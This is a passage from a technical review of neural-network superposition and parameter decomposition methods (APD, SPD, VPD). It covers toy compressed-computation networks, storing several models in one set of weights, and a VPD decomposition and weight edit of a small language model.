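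They expect lower errors in larger networks because the number of nearly orthogonal parameter vectors grows exponentially with the number of weights. By the same calculation as for features, a space of one million weights has at least 70 billion directions with overlaps of at most 0.01. L3D's directions could therefore outnumber the weights. This wouldn't contradict Bushnaq, one of the method's authors, because the directions don't have to sum to the weights or switch off separately. The experiments don't test whether the directions can outnumber the weights, since the first network has 20 weights for its 5 directions and the second has 100 for its 10, not counting biases.

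Small overlaps also help less in parameter space than in activation space. Features can share dimensions because only a few are active at once, but a network's weights contain all its circuits on every input. Suppose we add up T components, each a random unit vector in a space of N weights, and use a dot product to detect one of them in the sum. The signal is 1 and the noise is about √(T/N), so they are equal when T = N. With 70 billion components in a million weights, the noise is about 260 times the signal. Circuits in superposition work because the inactive ones receive almost no input. Small overlaps between the parameter vectors don't guarantee this, because it depends on the activations.

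### Whole models in one set of weights

*Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues, 2019) describes an older method for storing several full-size networks in one set of weights. The method scrambles each model with its own key, then adds the scrambled models together. In the simplest version, a key is a random list of +1s and −1s, with one sign for each input to a layer. The method multiplies a model's weights by these signs to store it, and multiplies the input by the same signs to use it.

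For example, take two models with a single neuron each:

| | Weights | Key | Scrambled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 3, 4) |
| Model 2 | (2, 2, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (2, −2, 1, −1) |
| Stored sum | | | (3, 0, 4, 3) |

On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the first key retrieves 3 + 0 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is correct. The second retrieves 3 − 0 + 4 − 3 = 4, but Model 2 alone would output 6. The difference of 2 is noise from Model 1. In general, a key restores the signs of its own model and leaves those of the other models scrambled, so the other models' contributions partly cancel.

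If a layer's weights hold K models and its N inputs vary in only r directions, the noise is roughly √((K − 1)r/N) times the signal. With 50 models, the noise is seven times the signal if the inputs vary in every direction, but about half the signal if they vary in 10 directions out of 2,000. This is why Cheung and colleagues assume that the data have far fewer dimensions than the input, as photographs do. They also train the models while they are in superposition, so training can adapt to some of the noise.

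They tested the method on 50 tasks in sequence. Each task was to recognise the same handwritten digits with the pixels in a different random order. Training an ordinary network on a new task tends to destroy what it learned before. After the last task, average accuracy on the ten most recent tasks was 61.8 percent for the ordinary network and 97.6 percent with sign keys. With hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, accuracy on the first task had barely changed after training on the 49 others.

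The models together have 50 times as many weights as the network stores, but the scrambled models sum exactly to the stored weights. The stored weights and the keys determine the retrieved weights, so the retrieved weights can't all vary independently. The tasks are closely related, and the network must receive the correct key for each one. The results therefore show that one set of weights can serve many related models, but not that it can hold 50 arbitrary ones.

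Keys can themselves take up much of the storage. A sign key needs only one sign per input, but a general rotation, which Cheung and colleagues found worked best in small networks, needs about as many numbers as a separate network. In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) left the shared weights random and untrained. For each task, they learned a mask that switches some of the connections off, so everything specific to a task is in its mask. They reached 2,500 tasks of the shuffled-digit kind. On a set of image classification tasks, the masks and the shared network took 195 megabytes and reached 89.6 percent accuracy, while separate networks took 10.2 gigabytes and reached 92.6 percent.

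### The counts side by side

The table assumes layers of width D with about D² weights and a fixed number of bits per weight. In the row for embedded circuits, d is the width of each circuit and z is the number of circuits active at once.

| What one counts | How many fit | Can it exceed the number of weights? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the activations | Exponentially many in D | Yes | Few are active at once, and the weights that write them don't count |
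| ANDs that one could read out | About T²/2 from roughly T weights, up to logarithms | Yes | The list is fixed, and the read-outs don't count |
| ANDs that one can choose freely, in order | At most about D²/log D | No, in large networks | The same architecture must handle every list |
| Embedded circuits | About D²/(z²d²) with noise, or D²/d² in blocks when z = 1 | No | One can choose each circuit's weights freely |
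| Components that switch on and off separately | At most D² | No | They must be linearly independent |
| Nearly orthogonal directions in parameter space | Exponentially many in D² | Yes | They needn't sum to the weights or switch off separately |
| Full-size models retrieved with keys | 50 related ones in the tests | Yes, counting all the retrieved weights | One can't choose those weights independently, and retrieval is noisy |

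## What trained toy networks do with shared neurons

The first trained network that seemed to share neurons the way the constructions do turned out to be misleading.

### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues built this network as a test case for APD. It has 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1. A fixed random embedding matrix assigns each input a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. Fifty ReLU neurons read from this space and write back to it, while a residual connection carries the embedded inputs past them unchanged. The transpose of the embedding matrix then maps the result to 100 outputs. Output i should equal xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The residual connection supplies xᵢ, so the neurons appear to have to compute the 100 ReLUs.

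The obvious solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. When an ignored input is active, it is positive half of the time, and its squared error then averages 1/3, so its expected loss is 1/6. Averaged over all 100 inputs, the loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs nearly alike. At xᵢ = 1, for example, it output about 1.6 instead of 2. It seemed to compute 100 imperfect ReLUs on shared neurons.

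### How mixing lowers the loss

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Jai Bhagat, Sara Molas-Medina and colleagues traced the advantage to the residual connection. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions aren't quite perpendicular, and their dot products are typically about 0.03 in size. When one input is active at full strength, the residual connection therefore also adds or subtracts about 0.03 at each of the other 99 outputs. The neurons have to correct this, so their real target is ReLU(x) + Mx, where the mixing matrix M is the identity matrix minus the matrix of dot products between the input directions.

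This reduction let Bhagat and colleagues drop the embedding and choose M themselves. Without mixing, the network did no better than the obvious solution on sparse inputs. When they trained a network with mixing and then continued training without it, the loss immediately rose to that of the obvious solution, so the better solution depended on the mixing itself. They then varied the typical size of M's entries from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell until the size reached about 0.03, then rose.

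A network with two inputs and one neuron shows how mixing can help. Suppose exactly one input is active, at 1 or −1. The neuron can serve only x₁, or it can read x₁ + x₂ and write the same amount to both outputs. With a mixing of 0.3, the target for x₁ = 1 changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.3), and the target for x₂ = 1 from (0, 1) to (0.3, 1). The average squared errors are:

| | No mixing | Mixing of 0.3 |
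|---|---|---|
| Neuron serves only x₁ | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Neuron serves both inputs | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Without mixing, serving both inputs gives (0.5, 0.5) for either one, which is no better on average than getting one right and missing the other. Mixing brings the two targets closer together, so (0.65, 0.65) is reasonably close to both. It also adds an error of 0.09 for negative inputs, when the neuron is off. As mixing grows, this added error eventually outweighs the benefit of closer targets.

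A limit on matrix rank explains the tie without mixing. Suppose we activate each of the 100 inputs in turn at strength 1 and write the outputs as the columns of a matrix. Perfect ReLUs would give the identity matrix. But 50 neurons can only produce a matrix of rank at most 50, and every such matrix differs from the identity by a total squared error of at least 50. The obvious solution, which handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the other 50, has exactly that error. So with one active input and no biases, no arrangement of shared neurons can beat it on squared error.

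With mixing, the matrix to approximate is I + M, which stretches some directions and shrinks others. Fifty neurons can match the 50 most stretched directions and leave less error in the rest. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons read and write mostly within the subspace of M's top 50 eigenvalues. Extending the two-input calculation to 100 inputs, with random symmetric mixing and no negative incoming weights, gives a lowest loss of about 0.063 and a best mixing size of about 0.028. This calculation isn't in the paper, but both results are close to the measured values.

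The paper doesn't fully explain the solution. Weights derived from M alone, by a factorisation that keeps the incoming weights non-negative, also beat the obvious solution for some mixing sizes, but they didn't match the trained network's loss and were less sparse. The comparison with 0.083 is also imperfect because that figure applies only without mixing.

### Changing how training counts errors

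Squared error gives one large error the same loss as many small ones whose squares add up to the same total. Raising errors to the fourth power penalizes the large one much more. In the two-input example without mixing, serving both inputs now gives a loss of 0.125 for either positive input, while ignoring x₂ gives a loss of 1 whenever x₂ is positive.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, made this change, which Bushnaq had suggested. They removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing, and trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLUs of 100 inputs that are each active 2 percent of the time. Under squared error, the network computed the ReLUs of half the inputs and ignored the rest. Under the fourth-power loss, it computed all 100 about equally well, with a loss about 28 times lower than that of the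 obvious solution. Training with any exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error about as evenly.

Each input connects to a set of 5 to 7 neurons, called its codeword, with weights of about 0.34, and to the other neurons with weights of about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The outgoing weight matrix is close to a scaled version of the incoming matrix's pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes closest to undoing it.

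Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the codewords identify the inputs by placing the activations that one input produces on its codeword onto the codeword of another input. They did this for every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length. The largest output always belonged to the second input, so which neurons are active, rather than their exact activation values, determines which output is largest.

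Given the codewords, three numbers describe most of the network: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all others, and a scale for the outgoing matrix. A network rebuilt this way had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. One that used codewords the researchers designed, with five neurons each and small overlaps, had 1.12 times the loss. The trained weights vary around 0.34, for reasons that are only partly clear. Neurons in more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67 percent of the variation.

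The outputs reach only about 81 percent of their correct values. The researchers explain this as a way to reduce interference, because shrinking an active output also shrinks the signal that leaks into the others. Some leakage must remain because of the rank limit. If a matrix of rank 50 has 0.81 in all 100 diagonal entries, the squares of all its entries sum to at least 81²/50, or 131. The diagonal accounts for half of that, and the rest is leakage, typically at least 0.08 at each of the 99 outputs that should be zero.

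One positive input at full strength therefore causes a total squared error of at least 0.69, compared with an average of 0.5 for the obvious solution. So the shared neurons don't improve accuracy by every measure. They replace a few complete failures with many small errors. This is useful if a later layer can remove the small errors with a threshold, as the constructions require, but this network has no later layer in which to test that.

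### A dense network for all pairs

In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained a network, usually with 1,000 neurons, on the universal AND of 100 inputs, three of which were active at a time. The trained network connected every input to every neuron, unlike the sparse construction by Hänni and colleagues. Each neuron's input weights took roughly two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of them and −0.25 for the rest.

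For any pair of inputs, the neurons then fall into four classes. If each neuron also adds 0.05 and no other input is active, they output:

| Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Neither active | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First and last rows minus the middle two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

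Averaging the neurons in each class and multiplying the last row by four gives the AND. A different pair of inputs sorts the same neurons into different classes, so every neuron contributes to all 4,950 ANDs. Averaging also reduces the noise from other active inputs. The network didn't give each AND its own neuron even when it had enough neurons.

Newgas argues that the dense solution has less noise when few inputs are active, because each read-out averages over all the neurons instead of only those that receive both inputs. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours spreading a computation out. He calls the noise estimates approximate. The sparse construction is also designed for much larger networks, which makes the comparison less direct. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, its formula (using natural logarithms) would connect each input to 67 percent of the neurons.

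The pattern depends on sparsity: with ten or more active inputs, the network began to learn cruder solutions, such as outputting 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs. When Newgas fixed the incoming weights at random values and trained only the read-out, the read-out weights followed a similar pattern. The two-valued incoming weights improved the loss over random ones only by a constant factor. Random incoming weights can therefore support much of the computation, as Hänni and colleagues proved for random layers.

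### More neurons with the same number of weights

If interference comes from sharing neurons, spreading the same number of weights over more neurons should reduce it. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues tested this in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025), using a task with 32 inputs in eight groups of four, called clauses. The correct answer is yes if all four inputs of at least one clause are active.

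Suppose one neuron detects two clauses of four inputs each, with a weight of 1 on every input and a threshold of 3. If three inputs of the first clause and two of the second are active, the total input minus the threshold is 5 − 3 = 2, so the neuron fires although neither clause is complete. With a separate neuron for each clause and the same threshold, the results would be 0 and −1, and neither neuron would fire. The eight incoming weights are unchanged, but each clause now has its own threshold.

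Kong and colleagues started from a trained network with eight neurons and split each neuron in two. The halves divided the incoming weights between them and both kept the original threshold and outgoing weight. The researchers then set the smallest weights to zero, to make up for the additional outgoing weights, and trained further:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 neurons, not split | 78.7% |
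| 16 neurons, split at random | 88.7% |
| 16 neurons, each clause kept together | 99.4% |

Random splits help because they usually separate clauses that share a neuron. If the halves are equal, two clauses stay together only when all eight of their inputs land in the same half, which happens about once in 400 splits. But random splits also break up individual clauses. Each neuron's split keeps a given clause whole only about 10 percent of the time. By that estimate, about four in ten clauses are broken up in all eight neurons, which may explain why random splitting did less well.

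The gains were largest when neurons were scarce, and they also appeared in image classifiers. On one set of image features, a network split from 32 neurons matched an unsplit network with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. But on images, splits based on estimated features did no better than random ones. Extra width alone wasn't enough, since networks with the same numbers of neurons and weights generally did worse when their halves could share inputs. Kong and colleagues worked with small networks and left language-model architectures to future work.

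### How these networks' weights divide

The second column of the table gives what the papers report about sharing. The other columns follow from the networks' wiring and weights.

| Network | Functions per neuron | Functions per incoming weight | Split by input | Split by function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues, 100 ReLUs | Several | All 100 | Sums to the weights | The same split |
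| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 100 ReLUs | 10 to 12 | 1 | Sums to the weights | The same split |
| Newgas, 4,950 ANDs | All | 99 | Incoming weights sum | Full copies sum to 99 times the incoming weights |
| Kong and colleagues, 8 clauses before splitting | Several | 1 | Incoming weights sum | Incoming weights sum, but clauses share thresholds and outgoing weights |

In the fourth-power network, the component for input i consists of the weights from that input to the neurons and the weights from the neurons to output i. At least ten components share each neuron, but every weight belongs to exactly one component, so the components sum exactly to the network's weights. When an input is absent, removing its weights to the neurons changes nothing, but removing the weights from the neurons to its output removes the leakage into that output, which is typically 0.08 or more when another input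 is at full strength. The components therefore meet the ablation condition only approximately, with an error equal to this leakage.

In the network of Braun and colleagues, the embedding spreads every input over all 1,000 coordinates, so each weight is used for every input. The 100 input directions are still linearly independent, so each input can have its own piece of the incoming weight matrix that outputs zero for all the other inputs. These pieces sum to the full matrix, except for a part that never receives a signal.

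The universal-AND network is harder to divide by AND. Each incoming weight is shared by the 99 pairs that include its input. If every pair got an equal share and the added 0.05 stayed in place, the largest negative weight would shrink from −0.25 to about −0.0025. Two such weights couldn't bring a neuron down to zero, so the ReLU would never act, and the combination in the last row of the table of neuron classes would always be 0. This rules out equal shares, but not every division. The read-out weights can be divided by AND because each contributes to only one output.

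None of these four networks computes on features in superposition, because none receives more features than its input space has dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained two versions that do receive more, one with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 50 neurons, the other with 1,000 features in 500 dimensions and 500 neurons. Both spread their errors over all the features, the smaller one less evenly. Their incoming matrices are square, and if they are invertible, then by the trace argument used for 5I they can't be sums of exact rank-one pieces for every feature. Approximate pieces might still be enough after the ReLU, but the researchers measured only the errors in these versions, not the pattern of the weights.

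## Methods that require the components to sum to the weights

The divisions of toy networks in the previous section came from inspecting their wiring. In a language model, nobody knows the circuits in advance, so researchers have developed methods that learn the components by training. APD, SPD and VPD come from overlapping groups of authors and share three aims:

- The components sum to the network's weights.
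- Any one input needs as few of them as possible.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

It's easy to satisfy two of these aims without learning anything about the network. If the whole network is treated as one component, the sum is exact and each input needs only one component, but that component is as complicated as the network. If every weight is its own component, the sum is exact and the components are very simple, but most inputs need a huge number of them.

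### APD: full-size components

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the 2025 method of Braun and colleagues, learns full-size components. As Bushnaq and colleagues summarise the method in their SPD paper, training repeats these steps:

1. Run the original network on an input and use gradients to estimate how much each component matters for the output.
2. Add up the k components with the largest estimates and run the network again with only those weights.
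3. Adjust the components to bring the second output closer to the first.
4. Penalise any difference between the sum of all the components and the original weights, and penalise components whose matrices have high rank.

The gradient estimates can be wrong. Suppose one component contributes 0.9 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes −1. The neuron receives −0.1 and outputs zero, and small changes to either component leave the output at zero. Both gradients are therefore zero, which suggests that neither component matters, but removing the second component makes the neuron output 0.9.

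The number k, the expected number of active components per input, is also hard to choose because one has to set it before knowing what the components are. Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD found the right parts of toy networks only within a narrow range of settings.

### SPD: rank-one pieces and random ablations

To save memory, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaces the full-size components with rank-one subcomponents. In the toy networks, it was obvious which subcomponents belonged together, so SPD didn't need a procedure for grouping them into larger components.

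SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with direct tests. It gives each subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 on every input. An importance of 0 means that one can remove any amount of the subcomponent without changing the output, and 1 means that one can't remove any of it. Training works as follows:

1. For each subcomponent, a very small network predicts its importance g. The small network sees only one number, the weighted sum of the activations that the subcomponent's row computes.
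2. SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays whole. If g is 0.2, at least a fifth of it remains, and if g is 0, it may disappear completely.
3. SPD runs the network with these altered weights and compares the output with the original.
4. It adjusts the subcomponents and the predictions to reduce the difference, while penalising high importances and any failure of the subcomponents to sum to the weights.

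SPD penalizes importances because otherwise every prediction could be 1, and it would never remove anything. The penalty lowers the predictions until removing more would damage the output, so there is no need to choose k. Altering every matrix at once gives a noisy training signal, so SPD also runs the test while altering only one matrix at a time.

Cutting a necessary subcomponent in half doubles the penalty, because the output still needs both halves and each has an importance of about 1. Methods that penalise the strength of activations don't always discourage splitting. If the penalty is the square of the strength, for example, replacing one activation of 1 with two activations of 0.5 reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.5.

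### VPD: damaging ablations and a remainder

Random ablations can miss rare failures. Suppose the output changes only if ten particular subcomponents keep more than 90 percent of their strength while ten others keep less than 10 percent. If all twenty have an importance of zero, a random draw produces this combination about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026, therefore also searches for harmful combinations. It repeatedly adjusts how much of each subcomponent it removes to increase the error, then trains the subcomponents to reduce that error. It can still remove only as much of each subcomponent as the predicted importance allows.

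In APD and SPD, a penalty pushes the sum towards the original weights, so the match is only approximate. VPD makes it exact by adding a remainder, which is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. The remainder can have any rank, so it could hide a complicated computation. To discourage this, Bushnaq and colleagues fix its importance at zero on every input. The ablations can then remove any amount of it, and training penalises any resulting damage. A further penalty on its squared entries keeps it small.

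The harmful ablations enforce the 2026 paper's strict sense of "mechanistically faithful", which requires every subset of components that includes the causally important ones to be enough to compute the output. For example, if two components add 2 and −2 to the same output, VPD has to count both as important, because removing either one alone changes the output.

This requirement also lets researchers combine explanations of different inputs. If one set of components explains the network's output on one input and another set explains its output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Without this property, correct explanations of individual inputs might not combine into a correct explanation of the network.

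VPD penalizes pieces that are needed often, which discourages it from merging circuits. For a piece that is fully important on n inputs in a batch, the penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). This expression is about 4,480 for one piece needed on 500 inputs, and about 3,990 in total for two pieces each needed on a different 250 inputs.

| | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the parts | Whole parameter vectors | Rank-one pieces of one matrix | Rank-one pieces of one matrix |
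| What enforces the sum | A penalty | A penalty | A remainder, which a penalty keeps small |
| How the method finds the necessary parts | Gradients and a fixed k | Learned predictions | Learned predictions |
| Ablations during training | All but the top k | Random amounts | Random and deliberately harmful amounts |
| What keeps the parts simple | A penalty on rank | Rank one | Rank one and a penalty on frequency |

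### An exact sum can take more storage

With APD, C components take C times as much storage as the network itself, even if they sum exactly to its weights.

Rank-one pieces are much smaller, but their storage adds up too. A matrix of 768 by 3,072, a size that occurs in the language model that VPD decomposed, has 2,359,296 weights. Each rank-one piece takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers to store:

| Rank-one pieces | Numbers stored | Compared with the matrix |
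|---|---|---|
| 100 | 384,000 | 16% |
| 614 | 2,357,760 | 99.9% |
| 768 | 2,949,120 | 125% |
| 3,072 | 11,796,480 | 500% |

The matrix can have a rank as high as 768, but 615 or more pieces take more storage than the matrix itself. If the rank is 768, an exact sum needs at least 768 pieces, which take at least 25 percent more storage than the matrix. The extra storage is unrelated to superposition, because singular value decomposition, which never produces more pieces than the rank, also requires it if one writes out every row and column in full.

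These methods are meant to reduce how much of the network is needed to explain a single output, not to compress the whole network, so the extra storage doesn't defeat their purpose. For example, the compressed-computation network has a 50-by-1,000 matrix leading into its neurons. SPD splits the matrix's 50,000 weights into 100 pieces that take 105,000 numbers to store. But if one input is active, only one piece matters, and describing it takes 1,050 numbers plus seven bits to identify which of the 100 pieces it is.

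Identifying the necessary pieces can itself require a large network. VPD predicts all the importances with a single transformer, the type of network that language models use, which reads activations from the whole target network. The transformer in the 2026 paper has eight layers of width 2,048. Those dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about 19 times as many as the 28 million that VPD decomposed. The transformer isn't part of the decomposed network, and researchers can check its predictions by ablation, but the short description of each input doesn't include the computation needed to find it.

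### Why a matrix may need more pieces than its rank

Using more pieces than are needed to build a matrix can reduce the number that each input needs, as with the embedding matrices of the toy networks. The matrix leading into the neurons of the compressed-computation network has a rank of at most 50, so 50 pieces are enough to build it. A typical input would need nearly all of those 50 pieces, but it would need only one if the matrix were split into 100 pieces, one for each of the 100 inputs.

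Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a version of this network with its 50 neurons split evenly between two layers. Each layer's incoming matrix has 25 rows and 1,000 columns, and SPD divided each matrix into 100 pieces, four times its maximum rank.

The toy models show that SPD can find more subcomponents than a matrix's rank. They don't support Bushnaq's stronger claim that the number of subcomponents can exceed the matrix's larger dimension, because SPD found only 100 subcomponents where that dimension was 1,000.

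The results for the language model are also inconclusive. VPD had more than 3,300 subcomponents available for at least one matrix with a maximum rank of 768, but many of the available subcomponents were almost never important. The layer with the most live subcomponents had 3,709, spread over six matrices that each have a rank of up to 768. That is an average of about 618 per matrix, so the number of live subcomponents may not have exceeded the rank of any matrix.

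A shortage of available subcomponents doesn't seem to explain this. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with from half to four times the original number of subcomponents available. Across the whole model, the number active at least once per million tokens (words or pieces of words) stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. Either this small model doesn't need more subcomponents, or VPD can't find them.

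*Weights Read and Write Features*, a later paper, uses far more pieces but doesn't require them to sum to the weights. It uses 24,576 rank-one pieces for a single matrix of GPT-2 small, 32 times the matrix's maximum rank. The paper tested VPD's sum and ablation requirements but left them out because their effects were mixed or negative. Its high count therefore isn't evidence that so many pieces can sum to a matrix and still be removed separately.

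### The dispute over the output matrix

In the compressed-computation network, APD and SPD both split the matrix leading into the neurons into one piece per input. APD also split the output matrix, which carries the neurons' results back to the rest of the network, into about 100 pieces, roughly one per input. But SPD split the output matrix into 50 pieces, many of which were important whenever any input was active. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 pieces as a single component of rank 50.

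They were originally unsure which answer to expect, but they now think APD was wrong because k was poorly chosen. Some of APD's components also responded partly to a second input, which SPD's did not, and SPD's components matched the strength of the original weights more closely.

The ablation requirement also supports SPD's answer. Each of the 100 inputs produces its own pattern of activity on the 50 neurons, so at least half of the patterns must be weighted sums of the others. As in the 5I example, the inputs with such patterns can't have separate pieces that are removable whenever the input is absent. No nonlinearity follows the output matrix in this network, so nothing can remove the errors that ablating such pieces would cause.

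If the penalty on importances was too high, SPD could also split the output matrix into about 100 pieces. Many of those pieces were slightly important for other inputs, the main importances fell far below 1, and the output became inaccurate. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of this splitting to predicted importances that could fall slightly below zero, which sometimes made SPD reverse the sign of a piece instead of removing it. Correcting this largely eliminated the extra pieces.

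The commenter in the forum discussion of Bushnaq and colleagues thought SPD's answer left out the interesting part, which is how the output matrix turns the activity of 50 neurons into 100 results. The inputs in this network are easy to read separately because they lie in a 1,000-dimensional space. The commenter expected SPD to work poorly on every output matrix in a transformer, since those also have a direct linear path to the final output.

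Bushnaq replied that the single component is probably what the network uses. He argued that when circuits are in superposition, reading out each circuit separately is "an incredibly noisy operation", and that it is often best to send all the neurons' activity through one linear map. He had made the same mistake in the 2024 version of *Circuits in Superposition*, and Linda Linsefors corrected him.

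The hand-built example with 1,000 circuits illustrates the problem, although the calculation isn't Bushnaq's. In that example, one circuit with a signal of 1 gives about 100 inactive circuits a reading of 1/5 instead of 0, and the next ReLU removes most of these errors. If an output matrix instead reads every circuit separately and writes each result in its own random direction, with no ReLU afterwards, the 100 errors add up to a vector of length √100/5 = 2, twice as long as the signal. A single linear map avoids this by passing on the neurons' activity without reading the circuits. The next layer can then read the circuits just before its own nonlinearity, which can remove the errors.

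The commenter asked whether there was any evidence for this noise in real models, and argued that training would arrange the features so that interference between them helps the model. Bushnaq doubted that interference could help in general. If it did, he would take that as strong evidence that superposition is the wrong description of the model. He agreed that the toy network, which probably doesn't compute in superposition, was a worse test than he had hoped. Training also can't change how the toy network's inputs interfere, because its embedding is fixed.

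Results from the language model are some evidence against the commenter's broader prediction. VPD split the model's output matrices into pieces with recognisable roles. For example, two pieces from the output matrices of different layers help predict a closing angle bracket. On one prompt, removing one piece reduced the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other reduced it to 0.243, and removing both reduced it to 0.046.

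This doesn't refute Bushnaq's argument about noise. Separate read-outs are noisy when there are more circuits than the neurons can keep apart, and the counts of live subcomponents don't show that any matrix in this model has that many circuits.

### VPD on a language model

The model has four layers and 67 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed six matrices in each layer, which together contain about 28 million weights. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and activations to predictions. Of the six matrices in each layer, one leads into the layer's 3,072 neurons, one leads out of them, and four belong to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.

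| Layer | Available subcomponents | Live subcomponents | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

A subcomponent counts as live here if its average importance is above one millionth. Each token uses 205 subcomponents on average, or 2.1 percent of the live ones. Storing those 205 takes 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, depending on which matrices they come from, which is at most 3 percent of the 28 million needed for the weights.

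In layer 1, the query matrix has 15 live subcomponents, the key matrix has 48, the value matrix has 226 and the attention output matrix has 97. The two matrices connected to the neurons have 462 between them. Storing all the layer's live subcomponents takes about 2.4 million numbers, compared with 7.1 million weights in the layer. The parts that seem necessary can therefore take far fewer numbers to store than the weights, even though all the parts together sum exactly to the weights. The rest of that sum comes from the remainder and the subcomponents that are almost never important.

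Not every subcomponent is specialised. One in the query matrix of layer 1 is important on 96.7 percent of tokens, and one in the key matrix on 99.8 percent. Together they direct attention to recent tokens. Both are spread over several attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Other subcomponents are more selective, such as one in a key matrix that responds to the word "it".

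The researchers tested the decomposition by running the model without the remainder and with different amounts of the subcomponents. The last column translates the prediction error into training effort. A value of 10 percent means that the altered model predicts only as well as the original did after a tenth of its training:

| Weights used | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
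| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random amounts of the unimportant subcomponents | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row measures the remainder by its effect. Leaving the remainder out raises the error by only 0.01, but that increase corresponds to losing almost a fifth of the training. Even if the remainder's effect is small, its entries could be large, because many of a network's weights may have little influence on its output.

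Removing all the subcomponents that VPD classifies as unimportant does more damage than removing random amounts of them. This is expected, because a random ablation leaves on average half of a completely unimportant subcomponent in place. But the damage also shows that the subcomponents classified as unimportant still make a difference together, so the 205 subcomponents per token are a useful but incomplete approximation of what the model computes.

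Deliberately harmful ablations do much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues report a KL divergence of about 67 when they set all the model's weight matrices to zero. The longest of the searches described earlier reached 60 percent of that value, although it could remove only what VPD classified as unimportant.

The choice of ablation test also changes how complicated a computation appears. When the researchers searched for the subcomponents needed to predict one closing bracket and removed all the others, 14 were enough. But those 14 failed completely once harmful ablations could restore parts of the others. For a similar prediction one token after the opening bracket, a search that included harmful ablations kept 162 subcomponents. A small set of weights that works in isolation may therefore be a poor guide to what the network does when all its weights are present.

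It is also unclear how well VPD works on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* applied it to one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights. A language model then had to pick out, from five texts, the one that didn't belong with the four on which a given piece was active. For VPD's pieces, it was right 20 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. The paper proposes a competing method and tested VPD on only one matrix, but the result suggests that VPD's success on the smaller model may not carry over easily.

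### Editing a single piece

If the pieces sum to a matrix, replacing one of them is a way to change the matrix. For example, splitting the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, −4) by columns gives two pieces, the second of which is the column (2, −4) times the row (0, 1). This piece adds a multiple of its column to the output, and the row determines which inputs it acts on. Replacing the column with (0, 5) gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (3, 5). The output for the input (1, 0) is still (1, 3), but the output for (0, 1) changes from (2, −4) to (0, 5).

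Bushnaq and colleagues used this to make the language model predict surprised faces such as ":o". They found six subcomponents in one of layer 2's output matrices that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They kept the row of one of these subcomponents and replaced its column with a multiple of the direction that makes the model predict "o". The multiple had to be negative because the row gives a negative number when an emoticon begins.

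The edit made "o" much more likely in the intended places. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a low-rank change to a matrix from examples. They measured side effects both on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and on text in general:

| LoRA's training examples | Fewer side effects near emoticons | Fewer side effects in general |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA | Manual edit |
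| 947 | LoRA | LoRA |

The manual edit needed no training examples of its own, while LoRA was trained on examples that the researchers selected using the VPD subcomponent. They acknowledge choosing this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, and they call the investigation very preliminary.

The edit shows that the subcomponent's row picks out emoticons fairly accurately, but it is weaker evidence about the sum. One can add a rank-one matrix to any weight matrix, whether or not the addition replaces an existing part. If the new column is strong enough, the edit would probably work almost as well with the old column still in place.

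## Methods whose components hold more weights than the layer

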